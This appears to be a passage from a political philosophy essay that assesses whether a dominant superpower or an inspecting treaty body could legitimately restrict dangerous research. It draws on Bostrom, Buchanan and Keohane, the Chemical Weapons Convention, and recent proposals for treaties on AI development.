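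None of these arrangements would have helped Szilard in the "easy nukes" story, because even a vague explanation would have given his secret away. In such a case, an authority could say only that it had a reason. If people had earlier given a panel the power to close a field of research without explanation, the closure would at least have followed a public rule. But a corrupt panel could use the same rule to close any field it liked, and nobody outside could tell the difference. The closure might be justified, but people would have much weaker grounds for thinking the authority had a right to order it. The authority could strengthen those grounds by publishing its reasons once someone had developed a defence.

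### A superpower and a treaty body

Bostrom's dominant superpower and a treaty body with inspectors would do very differently under these standards if the treaty body, unlike the secret inspectorate, published its rules, needed a judge's approval for searches and let an independent panel see its evidence.

| Condition | Dominant superpower | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing consent of rights-respecting democracies | Not met, because it imposes its scheme | Met for members, but not for states that refuse to join |
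| No persistent violation of basic rights | Depends on its conduct | Depends on its conduct, but victims can go to a judge |
| Benefit over the feasible alternatives | Met only if no treaty would work in time | Met only if its members let it act fast enough |
| Conduct that matches its stated rules | Hard to test, because it need not state any | Met if it keeps to its published rules |
| Outsiders can check and challenge it | Only as far as it allows | Met |
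| Penalties for mistakes | Only if it chooses to accept them | Met if the treaty includes them |

The superpower could strengthen its claim to legitimacy by publishing its evidence, depositing money to compensate its victims and inviting foreign judges to review its actions. If it were a democracy, its own courts and newspapers might expose its mistakes. After the invasion of Iraq, American investigators reported finding no stockpiles of the weapons their government had warned about. But voters have little reason to punish a leader for harming foreigners, and a superpower strong enough to stop any state could withdraw from any review it disliked.

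The treaty body's weakness is reliability. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how much speed governments will give up to protect themselves from abuse. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspected site in another member's territory. The executive council can block an abusive request within 12 hours, but only by a three-quarters majority. The inspected country may cover equipment unrelated to the accusation, and it has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Inspections this slow might work for a chemical factory, but someone could destroy a vial of a pathogen in minutes. In the convention's first 25 years, no member demanded such an inspection, partly because governments feared a political quarrel and retaliation.

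In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published a draft treaty to stop dangerous AI development. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would track advanced computer chips and verify that nobody was using them for forbidden work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies instead on rival powers deterring one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give one of them dominance. A treaty could provide for courts and published rules, whereas a state that relies on sabotage would judge for itself when a rival's project had become too dangerous.

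A treaty body could decide which laboratories to search and ask a superpower to force entry when a state refuses. The treaty body would not need its own army, and the superpower would need an independent decision from the treaty body before acting. But nobody could compel the superpower to act against an ally or to admit inspectors to its own laboratories. If the superpower used its power only against other countries' laboratories, the treaty body would fail the test of integrity, because it would claim to protect everyone from a danger while ignoring one of the most likely sources of that danger.

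The treaty body would also have to deal with Bostrom's decent democracy that refuses to monitor its people because its constitution protects their privacy. Buchanan and Keohane give such a state's consent weight, but not an absolute veto. For example, a body that tries to restrain a democracy fighting an unjust war does not become illegitimate merely because that democracy opposes it. Refusing inspectors becomes comparable once somebody has found a black ball and the refusal endangers people elsewhere. The treaty body might then be justified in sending inspectors without the country's consent, but if there is time, it should first show its evidence to the country's judges and let them arrange the search.
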